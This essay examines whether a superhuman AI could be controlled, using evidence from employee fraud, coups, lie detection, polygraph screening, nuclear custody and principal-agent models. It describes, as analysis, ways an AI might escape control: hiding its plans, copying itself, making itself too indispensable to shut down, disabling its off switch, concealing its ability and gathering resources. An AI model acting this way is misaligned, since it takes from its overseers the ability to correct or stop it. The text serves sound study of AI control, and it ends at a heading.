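# Can a superhuman AI be controlled if people cannot be?

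## What is the argument, and what does it mean to control an intelligent being?

The control problem in artificial intelligence (AI) is how people could keep an AI system doing what they want once it is more capable than they are. A superhuman AI here means one that would clearly exceed the best people at nearly all mental work, including planning and persuasion. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argues that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. He writes that an AI could work hundreds of times faster than a person, consider far more information at once, and join with other AIs in groups larger and more effective than any group of humans.

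The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the control problem a large part of his book on superintelligence. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) summarises his view of it as a principal-agent problem. That is the economists' name for the trouble that starts when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who has aims and knowledge of its own. An owner who hires a manager has this problem, and so does a patient who hires a surgeon. AI control is then an old difficulty with a new kind of agent, and the record with the old kind is discouraging. Some people conclude from that record that controlling a superhuman AI is a fantasy. Their argument runs as follows:

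1. Nobody has kept intelligent people reliably under control for long.
2. Their intelligence is what makes people hard to control.
3. A superhuman AI would have more intelligence than any person.
4. So nobody can control a superhuman AI for good.

The argument depends most on premise 2. Premise 1 is a claim about history, and premise 3 is true by definition. Without premise 2, they imply nothing about machines.

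The main reply is to deny premise 2. On this view, people are hard to control largely because their minds are closed to others. An employer cannot look inside an employee's head to see whether he means to steal, test him with the same temptation a thousand times, or remove the intention. The people running an AI system can at least attempt all three. If closed minds explain most of the poor record of controlling people, that record is a poor guide to what will happen with AI.

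### Who argues what

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is the best-known defender of the pessimistic conclusion. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states that less intelligent agents "can't permanently control" more intelligent ones. The forum essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* draws a similar conclusion from history, where a smarter and better organised newcomer typically rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself and the original inhabitants cannot undo the result. These precedents support premise 2 less than they seem to. The losing side in a conquest did not build the winner and could not read or change the winner's plans, so the cases fit the closed-minds explanation about as well as the intelligence explanation.

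Others compare AI with children. Peter Scott, a former NASA computer engineer, told the technology site Lifewire that we can no more ensure that we can control AI than that we can control our children: "We raise them right and hope for the best." *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?* (2019), an essay on the blog Human Iterations, makes the comparison more angrily. It describes a long tradition of disciplining children until they carry a "cop stuck in their head", in the hope that this will still restrain them when they are strong. The comparison suits the argument because parents start out knowing more and being stronger than their children, then lose that advantage. But no parent has ever been able to inspect or edit a child's brain, and this is the difference cited in the reply to the argument.

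On the other side, the AI researcher Quintin Pope has argued that AIs are easier to control than people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, holds that designers can control how an AI behaves and that safety will improve gradually, as it did with jet engines. His position goes beyond denying premise 2, but it depends on something like that denial.

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, give some idea of how often people rely on the intelligence gap. They used transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast, which has interviewed many leading figures in AI, and had several language models break the guests' remarks on AI risk into premises and conclusions. The September 2026 revision counts 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity. The reasoning that a gap in intelligence makes AI uncontrollable appears in six chains of argument,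 from four speakers. Fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, depend instead on an AI having goals that diverge from human welfare.

So the argument from intelligence alone is a minority one even among the pessimists on that programme. The guests are not a random sample, and language models did the sorting, so the counts give only rough proportions. The closest argument to the reply is about as rare. Four speakers, in one chain each, argue that human oversight can manage the risk, partly because societies already manage powerful agents with laws and safeguards, and partly because people can enforce rules on machines more reliably than on other people.

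Truong and colleagues also looked for where an optimist and a pessimist first disagree. Across 7,477 pairs of arguments about existential risk, about 40 percent of these first disagreements concerned a causal claim, more than any other type. Premise 2 is a causal claim because it proposes an explanation of why people are hard to control, and that explanation is what is disputed.

However, denying it only blocks the inference from people to machines. A superhuman AI might still be uncontrollable for some reason that has nothing to do with people. The two explanations are also hard to separate. A toddler's brain is no more open to inspection than an adult's, yet parents read toddlers easily because toddlers are simple and bad at hiding things. How hard a mind is to read seems to depend partly on how clever it is compared with whoever is trying to read it.

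### Two definitions of control

Whether anyone has ever controlled an intelligent being depends a good deal on what counts as control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of losing control rarely establish what control is. They consider someone to be in control if that person can choose goals that are realistic but not bound to come about anyway, and can then reliably reach them. They shorten this to "set and get goals". They define a goal as a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody desires.

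The unusual feature of this definition is that it does not require control *of* anything in particular. A farmer with a splendid harvest who cannot cook will still go hungry, as Chin and colleagues point out, so power over the fields is not what the farmer ultimately needs. They list four requirements for being in control:

- the ability to set goals and to reset them later;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
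- enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances come up (they borrow the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things);
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

On this account, control comes in levels and is relative to who holds it, so one group may have control in a situation where another has lost it. This also means that people could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted the arrangements through which they get what they want.

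Aguirre defines control much more strictly. In his essay *Control Inversion*, meaningful human control of a superintelligent system has five properties. The overseer (whoever is trying to control the system) can understand what it is doing (comprehensibility), change its goals (goal modification), set limits that it stays within (behavioural boundaries), overrule a particular decision (decision override) and switch it off in an emergency (emergency shutdown). He argues that people could not have this control over superintelligence, partly by comparing them to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company.

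An airline passenger on her way to Lisbon chose the city and the date, and she will very probably arrive. She is in control of her trip by the definition of Chin and colleagues, except that she cannot change the goal between take-off and landing. She controls nothing by Aguirre's five conditions, because she does not understand what the crew and the autopilot are doing and cannot redirect the aircraft, overrule the captain or make the crew land early if she changes her mind. Others hold some of these powers, since the airline can divert the flight and air traffic controllers can order a change of course, but the passenger gets her goal without holding any of them.

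The choice of definition therefore largely settles premise 1 before anyone looks at the evidence. Premise 1 looks doubtful if control means getting what one set out to get, because people control other intelligent people in that sense all the time, including pilots and surgeons. If control means meeting all five of Aguirre's conditions, premise 1 is almost trivially true, since no employer fully understands an employee or can rewrite what he wants. But that would do little to support the pessimist's conclusion about AI, because opening up a machine might let people understand it and rewrite what it wants.

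A workable definition between the two is that control is the ability to set goals for a system and reliably have them met, including the ability to correct or stop it. A passenger lacks control under this definition because they can't correct or stop the service and merely depend on it going well. The definition doesn't require an overseer to understand the agent, since whether control requires understanding is one of the things in dispute, and it would be odd to settle that by definition.

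This is close to an older usage in the study of management, where control is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", a definition that Manheim and Homewood (2025) trace in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They reserve the word for measures that prevent a failure before or while a system acts. They use "oversight" for measures that come afterwards or belong to policy, and that work by detecting failures, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid the next one. For example, a lock on a till is control, while an audit is oversight. An audit may be adequate for a shop, where the owner can recover from a theft, but it is much less useful where nobody can repair the first serious failure.

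### Control and alignment

An AI is aligned when its own aims match what its overseers want, so they don't have to force it. People often confuse alignment with control, but either can easily exist without the other. For example, a prisoner in a well-run prison is under control even if he shares none of the warden's aims, while a devoted friend shares a person's aims without being controlled.

In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Vincent Conitzer makes the idea of alignment more exact by imagining humans who align themselves with ants. These humans do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts, rather than looking after ants well by human standards. An AI that ran the world kindly, according to its own idea of kindness, would not be aligned in this sense, even if the results were pleasant. But an ant's concepts may be too limited to offer any useful guidance, and Conitzer raises the same worry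 about human concepts.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* presents Bostrom's catalogue of control methods, which divides along a similar line. Some methods limit what an AI can do, by confining it physically, cutting it off from information, running it on inferior hardware, or shutting it down if it becomes too dangerous. These are meant to work even if the AI has bad aims. Other methods try to give it good aims, for instance by teaching it to behave within limits.

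*Human Control* (2023) makes the distinction mathematical for the case of switching an AI off. There are two routes. In one, people ask for a shutdown when they need it and the AI obeys. In the other, the AI's own alignment brings about the shutdown. For the first route, write $H=0$ for a human request to shut down and $S=0$ for the AI being off. Obedience requires

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \operatorname{do}(H=0))=1,$$

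where $\pi$ stands for the AI's way of behaving and "do" means that someone steps in and makes the request happen, whatever would have happened otherwise. Shutdown must then follow with certainty. A weaker condition is $P^{\pi}(S\neq 0, H=0)=0$, which requires only that no actual request ever goes unheeded. The difference matters, because an AI could satisfy the weaker condition by arranging that nobody ever asks.

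Even the stronger condition is flawed, because an AI can make itself so indispensable that switching it off would do real damage. Even a perfectly vigilant human would then have no reason to ask for it to be switched off. An office is in a similar position when only one person understands the payroll.

The capability gap is the amount by which a controlled agent's ability exceeds its overseer's. As it grows, the line between control and alignment blurs. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) observes that a corrigible superintelligence, meaning one that accepts correction and shutdown, would be accepting constraints it could overcome. If it accepts them because it values doing so, the overseers have been relying on alignment all along, and the original problem remains. The paper also allows that a capable enough agent might reason its way to accepting correction because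 human trust is useful to it. The overseers would then still depend on the agent's motives, and would have to hope that its reasoning kept leading to the same conclusion.

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that even perfect alignment would leave control impossible or meaningless, because people and a superhuman AI would differ so much in speed, complexity and depth of thought. Similarly, an heir who can neither understand his trustee's decisions nor dismiss him has no control over him, even if the trustee is good and the heir lives very comfortably.

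### For a time and for good

The premises are about control "for long", but the conclusion is about control "for good", which is different. A parent controls a four-year-old fairly well and a thirty-year-old hardly at all. The comparison with children is therefore evidence about permanent control, but it gives no reason to think that control must fail in the early years. If anything, it suggests that early control is possible.

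The word "permanently" matters in Yampolskiy's sentence in *On Controllability of AI* because it leaves open the possibility of temporary control. Aguirre makes the stronger claim that the first developer of a superintelligence would not control it "for long if at all". Someone could agree that control would not last long, but still think it possible for a while and worth having in the meantime, just as people lock their doors without expecting the lock to stop every burglar forever.

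### What there is to open

The reply depends on people being able to access the inside of an AI. An ordinary computer program is a list of instructions for doing a task. A modern AI system instead learns how to do the task from data or experience, as Aguirre explains on the website Keep the Future Human.

Most such systems are neural networks, which are very large arrangements of simple arithmetic units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. The stored numbers, called weights, are what the network has learned, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one question to the next. The numbers that the units compute, called activations, change with every input. Very roughly, the weights correspond to a person's lasting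 knowledge and habits, and the activations to their current thoughts.

The standard training method is gradient descent, which changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces a measured error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight $w$, which starts at 2, and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The network gives 4, so the squared error is $(4-6)^2=4$. The slope of that error with respect to $w$ is $2\times(4-6)\times 2=-8$, so raising $w$ lowers the error. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slope, say 0.05 times its size, which moves $w$ from 2 to 2.4. The answer is now 4.8 and the squared error is 1.44. Training a large network repeats this step many times, adjusting billions of weights at once.

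A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, is usually trained first to reduce its error in predicting the next fragment of a text. Later rounds of training reward it for giving answers that people prefer or for completing tasks. Programmers don't write a goal or a belief into a known place in the network at any stage. Whatever aims the system ends up with are spread through the weights, along with everything else it has learned.

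Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. Unlike activations, it is in ordinary language, so an overseer can read it without special tools. But the network writes this text one fragment at a time, and the text does not show the arithmetic that produces each fragment.

Anyone who holds the weights and runs the model can record and change any of these numbers. This is inside access, and no overseer of a human being has ever had anything like it. A system is a black box to someone who sees only its inputs and outputs. Inside access does not bring understanding, though, and a separate field called interpretability studies what the numbers represent and how they produce behaviour. Michael Berthold, co-founder of the data science company KNIME, asked in comments to Lifewire how researchers can control these systems if they don't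 understand how the systems reach their decisions. Manheim and Homewood find a similar condition in control theory, a branch of engineering, where controlling a system depends on knowing the system and getting enough feedback from it. A complete printout of a network's weights does little to meet that condition, just as a complete list of the molecules in a man's brain would do little to tell his employer whether he plans to steal.

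## How reliably are people controlled?

The argument that nobody can control a superhuman AI starts from the claim that nobody has kept intelligent people reliably under control for long. This could mean that people never control one another, that they do it imperfectly, or that they manage it for a while but always fail in the end. The evidence comes mostly from fraud investigators, political scientists and psychologists, and some of it comes much closer than the rest to giving a failure rate.

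### Employees and managers

Since 1996, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud, has published studies of employees who steal from or cheat their own organisations. For the latest, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), examiners each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

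The typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone noticed it, and the median loss was $104,000. The typical duration fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 in 2022, and has not improved since. If control includes the ability to correct things, the record on recovering money looks worse than the record on detection. In 56 percent of cases the organisation recovered none of its money, and in only 15 percent it recovered all of it.

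ACFE can't calculate a failure rate from these cases because it has data only on frauds that somebody found, and it doesn't know how many employees had the chance to steal and didn't. The examiners estimate that organisations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year, but that is a professional guess.

The survey is better evidence about where control is weakest. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000, more than nine times the figure for ordinary employees. People with a postgraduate degree caused a median loss of $234,000, against $55,000 for people who had at most finished high school. Educated people also tend to hold senior jobs with access to more money, and ACFE does not separate the effect of education from that of seniority, so this difference may not show that intelligence makes people hard to control. Screening people before hiring them would not have helped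 much. ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) notes from the same survey that only 4 percent of the cases involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction.

Measuring the rate of fraud requires estimating how many frauds were never found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) does this for large public companies in the United States, using the aftermath of the Enron scandal. In 2001 the energy company Enron fell into an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen, and all of them now needed a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to distrust the old books, and journalists and investors were looking for similar frauds. A fraud that had begun before the scandal was therefore much more likely to be exposed at a former Andersen client than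 at another company.

The calculation starts from a simple identity. If $F$ means that a company commits fraud, then

$$\Pr(F)=\frac{\Pr(F,\ \text{caught})}{\Pr(\text{caught}\mid F)}.$$

Anyone can observe the numerator, which is the share of companies that commit fraud and get caught. The denominator is the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times. Dyck and colleagues estimated it by dividing the rate at which old frauds surfaced at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients. This ratio would equal the normal chance of detection if the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients had exposed every fraud there. The scrutiny presumably missed some, so the true chance is lower and more fraud is hidden than the method implies.

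By one estimate, a third of corporate frauds come to light, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. That implies that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (the interval is 7 to 14 percent), mostly by misleading investors about something important. Misstated accounts are far more common. In an average year, about 13 percent of companies had accounts that they later had to correct for something worse than a clerical error. If only about a third of such misstatements are caught, the true share is about 40 percent. The published figure is 41 percent.

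The estimate's weak point is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they did commit more fraud, that explains part of the extra fraud found at those companies, and ordinary detection works better than the estimate suggests. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier comparisons that found no such difference. They also note that all of the securities fraud is alleged, because the cases settled before a court could rule on anyone's intent. The estimate has also changed since a 2014 draft, in which the same economists put the share of companies engaged in fraud at one in seven and the share of frauds detected at a quarter.

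Even so, about nine companies in ten were not committing securities fraud in a given year. It is more worrying that two-thirds of frauds stayed hidden, because shareholders cannot correct what they do not know about. Both sides of the argument about AI can use this result. Closer inspection exposed more fraud, as people who favor examining an AI's internals would expect. But the previous auditor had been allowed to inspect the same books for years, so access alone had not been enough.

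### Soldiers and governments

Shareholders usually still own the company after a fraud, but a successful coup removes the overseer. Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced a now-standard dataset of coups in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They still update the list. The latest version adds an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026, and includes a notice that substantial revisions will follow within weeks, so any total is provisional.

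*Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* lists 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded. The same period contains more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there was about one attempt for every 25 country-years and one successful coup for every 50. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a coup. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois lists 1,161 events, including 472 successful coups.

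If every country independently faced a 2 percent chance of a successful coup each year, each country's chance of getting through 50 years without one would be $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 percent. In reality, the risk varies widely between countries. *Powell-Thyne coup data (V2015.09.30)*, an older version of the list, includes 96 countries, with 23 entries for Bolivia, 20 for Argentina and 14 for Sudan. Many other countries have never had an attempt. A country with a bad record can also improve, as Argentina has, where the army has not risen against the government since 1990.

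Recent coups show that a formal chain of command may not give a leader control of the army. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups on the continent in about five years. In Niger in 2023, the presidential guard overthrew the president it was supposed to protect, and its commander took his place. In Burkina Faso, the officer who overthrew the president in January 2022 also failed to control the army, and other officers overthrew him that September.

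Civilian control of the military is probably the closest human example of a weaker party controlling a stronger one, because the army could nearly always overthrow the government by force. In about 24 out of 25 country-years, it doesn't attempt a coup. However, the army's advantage is in weapons rather than intelligence, and anyone plotting a coup has to worry about whether other soldiers will join.

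### Reading a mind from the outside

Some people blame these failures on minds being closed to one another. That explanation requires people to be bad at reading each other, and there is very good evidence that they are. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 short statements by strangers, most often on audiovisual recordings, without training or equipment. In most of the experiments, half of the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

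The judges correctly identified statements as lies or truths 54 percent of the time. They recognised 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies, because people tend to believe what others tell them. Among the 292 groups that sorted statements into lies and truths, the best averaged 73 percent and the worst 31 percent, though much of that spread comes from small groups.

Bond and DePaulo later looked for people who are unusually good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual scores were around 75 percent, no higher than lucky guessing would have produced among so many people, and that experienced judges of lies did no better than inexperienced ones.

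These experiments probably understate what an ordinary overseer can detect. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the liar and the judge already knew each other, and the typical statement lasted less than a minute. An employer can watch someone for years and check what he says against bank statements. But those years seem to help mainly by giving other people time to notice something. ACFE found that 43 percent of frauds came to light through a tip, nearly three times as many as through the next most common route, and that more than half of the tips came from other employees. In 84 percent of cases the examiners could name at least one behavioural warning sign, but they already knew who was guilty, and because the survey covered only frauds, it doesn't show how many honest employees behaved the same way.

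People control each other without reading minds. They rely on documents, witnesses, and arrangements that make it hard to act alone. People are bad at detecting lies, which is strong evidence that they can't tell what others are thinking, but only modest evidence that they can't control each other.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The polygraph is the best-known attempt to overcome this problem by measuring physical responses. It records measures such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from the chart whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraphs, particularly their use by the US Department of Energy to screen staff at its laboratories.

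The review committee used 57 studies, most of them laboratory experiments with mock crimes, to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. It concluded that the test can tell lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection when the questions concern a specific incident and the person isn't trained to beat it. Screening is harder because a question such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information is so vague that an honest person may not be sure of the answer. The committee also worried about tricks for passing the test, which trained spies have the most reason to learn.

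The committee then considered an imaginary population of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if a liar and a truthful person were picked at random, the liar's chart would look more deceptive nine times in ten. A test no better than chance would score 0.50. The assumption is generous, since the median in the National Research Council's 52 laboratory datasets was 0.86. Examiners can still choose how suspicious a chart must look before they fail someone, and the committee compared two such thresholds.

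| Result for 10,000 employees | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

On the sensitive setting the test catches 8 of the 10 spies, but 1,606 people fail it. The chance that someone who fails is really a spy is

$$\frac{8}{8+1{,}598}\approx 0.005,$$

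or about one in 200. The test wrongly fails only 16 percent of loyal employees, but there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, so the false alarms swamp the real ones. The strict setting spares nearly all the innocent people and lets 8 of the 10 spies through. It also classifies more than 99.5 percent of the employees correctly, which sounds superb until one notices that passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

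A modest improvement in the polygraph would not make it good enough for screening. The sensitive test would have to fail only 8 loyal employees, instead of 1,598, for half of the people who fail it to be spies. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually send the people who test positive for a better one. The National Research Council found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and it concluded that federal agencies should not rely on the test to screen employees. It said the test might still deter some people or lead them to confess. The Department of Energy later cut its testing programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

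The same arithmetic applies to any imperfect search for rare liars, including a search of an AI's activations. But spies were rare in the example, and an organisation in which 9,990 of 10,000 people are loyal is doing well, even if it does not know who the other ten are.

### Where control has held

Most people comply most of the time, but some of them are aligned rather than controlled, like a cashier who would not steal even if the till had no lock. Low rates of fraud and coups therefore reflect an unknown mixture of good controls and people who did not want to misbehave.

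The custody of nuclear weapons is a better test, because governments designed it on the assumption that some of the people involved might be disloyal, unstable or mistaken. American rules require two people to be present for critical steps, so that neither can act alone. Many American weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which prevent a crew from arming the weapon until someone higher up supplies the code. The armed services screen the people who work with the weapons and remove anyone they find unreliable. There is no public record, in any country, of anyone firing a nuclear weapon without authority or stealing a complete one.

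The record has some uncomfortable episodes in it:

- In April 1961 French generals in Algeria rebelled against their government while a nuclear device stood ready for testing in the Algerian desert. France exploded it during the revolt. Historians still argue about whether the government hurried the test to keep the device away from the rebels.
- In October 1962 American ships harassed a Soviet submarine near Cuba without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for use, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to talk him out of it.
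- In August 2007 an American crew loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber in North Dakota without realising that they had nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed that the warheads were missing from where they belonged.
- In 2014 the US Air Force revealed that dozens of its missile launch officers had cheated in their proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

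British missile submarines don't have coded locks, so a crew that acted together could launch without a code from London. That part of the British system depends on the crew not wanting to do so, which is another example of alignment.

A run of successes also cannot establish by itself that failures are very rare. The nuclear-armed states have held their weapons for roughly 500 state-years in total, without a theft or unauthorised launch. If each state-year is treated as a trial, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval at 3 divided by 500, or 0.6 percent a year for each state. At that rate, nine nuclear-armed states would have one theft or unauthorised launch about every 18 years. The true rate is probably much lower, because many safeguards would have to fail together.

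This success is also narrow. The rules prevent a few physical actions with objects that stay in place and can be counted, and they didn't stop the officers who worked under them from cheating on their tests. Nobody has tried as carefully to prevent every kind of harm people can do, and it would be hard to run a company or an army under such rules.

### Which version of the claim survives

People do sometimes control one another, unless control means something as strict as Aguirre's five conditions. Under the looser working definition, most large companies and most governments have control in most years. These records best support the view that such control is imperfect, and they also suggest that overseers often do not know when they have lost it.

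Whether people can be controlled permanently is harder to settle, because every record is finite. The usual argument against it assumes that the risk of failure stays constant. A 2 percent yearly risk of a coup, for example, makes a coup nearly certain over a long enough period. But if the risk starts at 2 percent and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 4 percent, so the chance of *ever* failing is below 4 percent. Permanent control therefore does not require perfect control in any particular year, but it does require the risk to keep falling towards zero. The risk fell a long way in Argentina, but progress can also stall, as it did in the detection of employee fraud, which improved for six years and then stopped improving.

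All of these overseers were roughly as intelligent as the people they oversaw, so even the best of these records don't show what happens when the overseer is much less intelligent. Human institutions have also lowered their risks largely by making changes after failures. Four-fifths of the organisations in ACFE's survey changed their anti-fraud controls after the fraud, which was possible because the organisations had survived and people were still in charge of them.

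## Would what restrains people also restrain a superhuman AI?

Most people who could rob their employer or overthrow their government never try. Some don't want to, and the rest might be punished and would need other people's help. Nobody is clever enough to ignore everyone else, and power is usually spread among many people. Most people also grew up learning to care about others. Some of these restraints would work much better than others on an agent far more capable than its overseers.

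### Punishment

The standard account of deterrence, which the economist Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, treats a would-be offender as someone weighing a gain against a risk. If $p$ is the chance of detection, $F$ the penalty and $g$ the gain, punishment deters when

$$pF>g.$$

Suppose a cashier could steal $2,000, but would lose $50,000 in wages and legal costs if her employer found out. If the employer catches one theft in ten, her expected penalty is $5,000, which is more than she would gain. Now suppose she gets better at hiding her thefts.

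| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Penalty that would just offset the gain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| 4% | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| 1% | $500 | $200,000 |
| 0.1% | $50 | $2,000,000 |

If the chance of detection falls below 4 percent, the employer can restore deterrence only by raising the penalty. The penalty has to grow without limit as that chance approaches zero, but a cashier has only so much to lose. Punishment therefore deters less as an agent gets better at outwitting its overseer, even if the overseer stays just as strict.

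The formula also assumes that an overseer can punish anyone it catches. That is reasonable for a cashier, since the police are much stronger than she is. If $q$ is the chance that the penalty follows detection, the condition becomes $pqF>g$. With a 10 percent chance of detection and a 20 percent chance of punishment if caught, the cashier's expected penalty is only $1,000, so the theft pays. For a general whose coup succeeds, $q$ is close to zero because he now runs the courts.

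A superhuman AI might lower $p$ by hiding its plans, and $q$ by copying itself elsewhere or making itself too useful to switch off. Those who blame the poor record of controlling people on our inability to read minds can address the drop in $p$, because reading an AI's plans would make detection more likely. Reading them would help with $q$ only if overseers did so early enough to stop the AI.

It isn't obvious what would count as a penalty for an AI. Prison would be one only if it interfered with something the AI was trying to do. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects any smart AI agent to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). If he is right, shutdown would be a real penalty, but the AI would also have a reason to disable its off switch.

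### Agents who know more than their principals

Employers don't rely on punishment alone, and economists have studied their other methods as answers to the principal-agent problem. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives everyday examples, such as a car owner whose mechanic recommends unnecessary repairs and a homeowner whose estate agent wants a quick sale. The problem arises only when the agent's aims conflict with the principal's, and it is usually hard to solve because the agent knows something the principal doesn't. If the estate agent earns a 3 percent commission, holding out for another $10,000 brings the seller $9,700 and the agent $300. The agent may therefore prefer to sell this week, and the seller can't easily tell whether a better offer would have come.

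LaCroix cites a result from the economists Laffont and Martimort that is probably the best theoretical support for inspecting an AI's internals. If an agent has no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls him perfectly, even when their aims conflict. Inspection might remove some of an AI's private information. But somebody still has to enforce the contract, and removing all private information is hard. The seller would need to know what buyers will pay as well as what the agent is thinking. Similarly, an overseer might read all of a superhuman AI's plans and still not know what they would lead to.

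Bostrom distinguishes two principal-agent problems in building a superintelligence. The first is the familiar one between the people who pay for the project and the scientists and engineers they hire. The "second principal-agent problem", as he calls it, is making sure that the AI does not harm the project's interests. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) argues that economists' usual tools are not good enough for the second problem, because they are imperfect in theory and in practice and so cannot eliminate large-scale risks. Humanity might not survive one failure to control a superintelligence, whereas a company can survive some fraud. Gans concludes that only taking away a powerful agent's ability to act can prevent harm, which in this case means not creating the agent.

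Bonuses and careful hiring would work less well on a superhuman AI than on people. Bonuses work when they are worth more than what the agent could get by cheating, so if an AI could take most of what its overseers own, they might have to offer it that much. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra illustrates the problem with hiring in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, with no adult ally to advise him. He can't tell a crook from an honest candidate, because the crook can do as well in the interviews and work trials. A real child would probably have a court to protect him, so how well the analogy fits AI depends on whether the overseers would have any ally as capable as the candidates.

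### Armies that obey civilians

A government needs an army strong enough to protect it, but an army that strong could also take power. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) uses a small model to show what keeps a general loyal.

A ruler chooses a general of competence $\theta$ and gives him resources $m$, so his army has strength $\theta m$. The ruler's own guards have strength 1. If the general attempts a coup, he succeeds with probability $\theta m/(\theta m+1)$. Ruling is worth 1 to him, a failed coup is worth 0, and his present privileges are worth $b$. Attempting a coup costs him $c$ whether or not he wins. If there is no outside enemy, he stays loyal when

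$$\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+1}\leq b+c.$$

This is close to the deterrence condition, with the general's privileges added to what he stands to lose. In the model's illustrations, $b$ is 0.25 and $c$ is 0.30, so he stays loyal if a coup has at most a 55 percent chance of success, which is the case when his army is no more than about 1.2 times as strong as the ruler's guards.

An outside enemy makes a general more loyal, because if he seizes power, he must then fight the enemy himself and may soon lose that power. The ruler can safely let the army grow to a strength of about 2.2 when the enemy's strength is 1, and to about 4.5 when it is 4. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the army loyal by limiting its resources, although this may leave the country poorly defended.

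In this model, coups happen only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler. The ruler may equip the army for a dangerous enemy, and if the enemy turns out to be weak, the general has a strong army and little to fear after taking over. This fits the view that control fails because of hidden information. McMahon and Slantchev find that the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's.

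The model is less encouraging about very capable agents. The limit is on competence multiplied by resources, so a ruler who appoints a general twice as competent must give him half the resources. Against an enemy of strength 1, the army can safely have a 69 percent chance of winning the war, whether the general's competence is 16 or 32. The more competent general saves the ruler money but makes him no safer. Similarly, the overseers of an extremely capable AI might have to restrict it so tightly that it would be little more useful to them than a weaker one.

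The ruler in the model can also see how competent the general is and decides what resources he gets, but a superhuman AI might hide some of its ability or acquire resources on its own. An army can be disloyal without attempting a coup. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save a ruler from a popular uprising.

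Many rulers counterbalance the army with presidential guards or militarised police outside its command. The political scientist Erica De Bruin has studied such rulers, and coups against them are less likely to succeed, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*. But the counterweight can itself turn on the ruler, as Niger's presidential guard did in 2023. Civilians keep control over generals who are better at warfare because a plotter needs other soldiers to join him, the army relies on the state for money, and many officers believe in civilian rule.

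### Dependence and divided power

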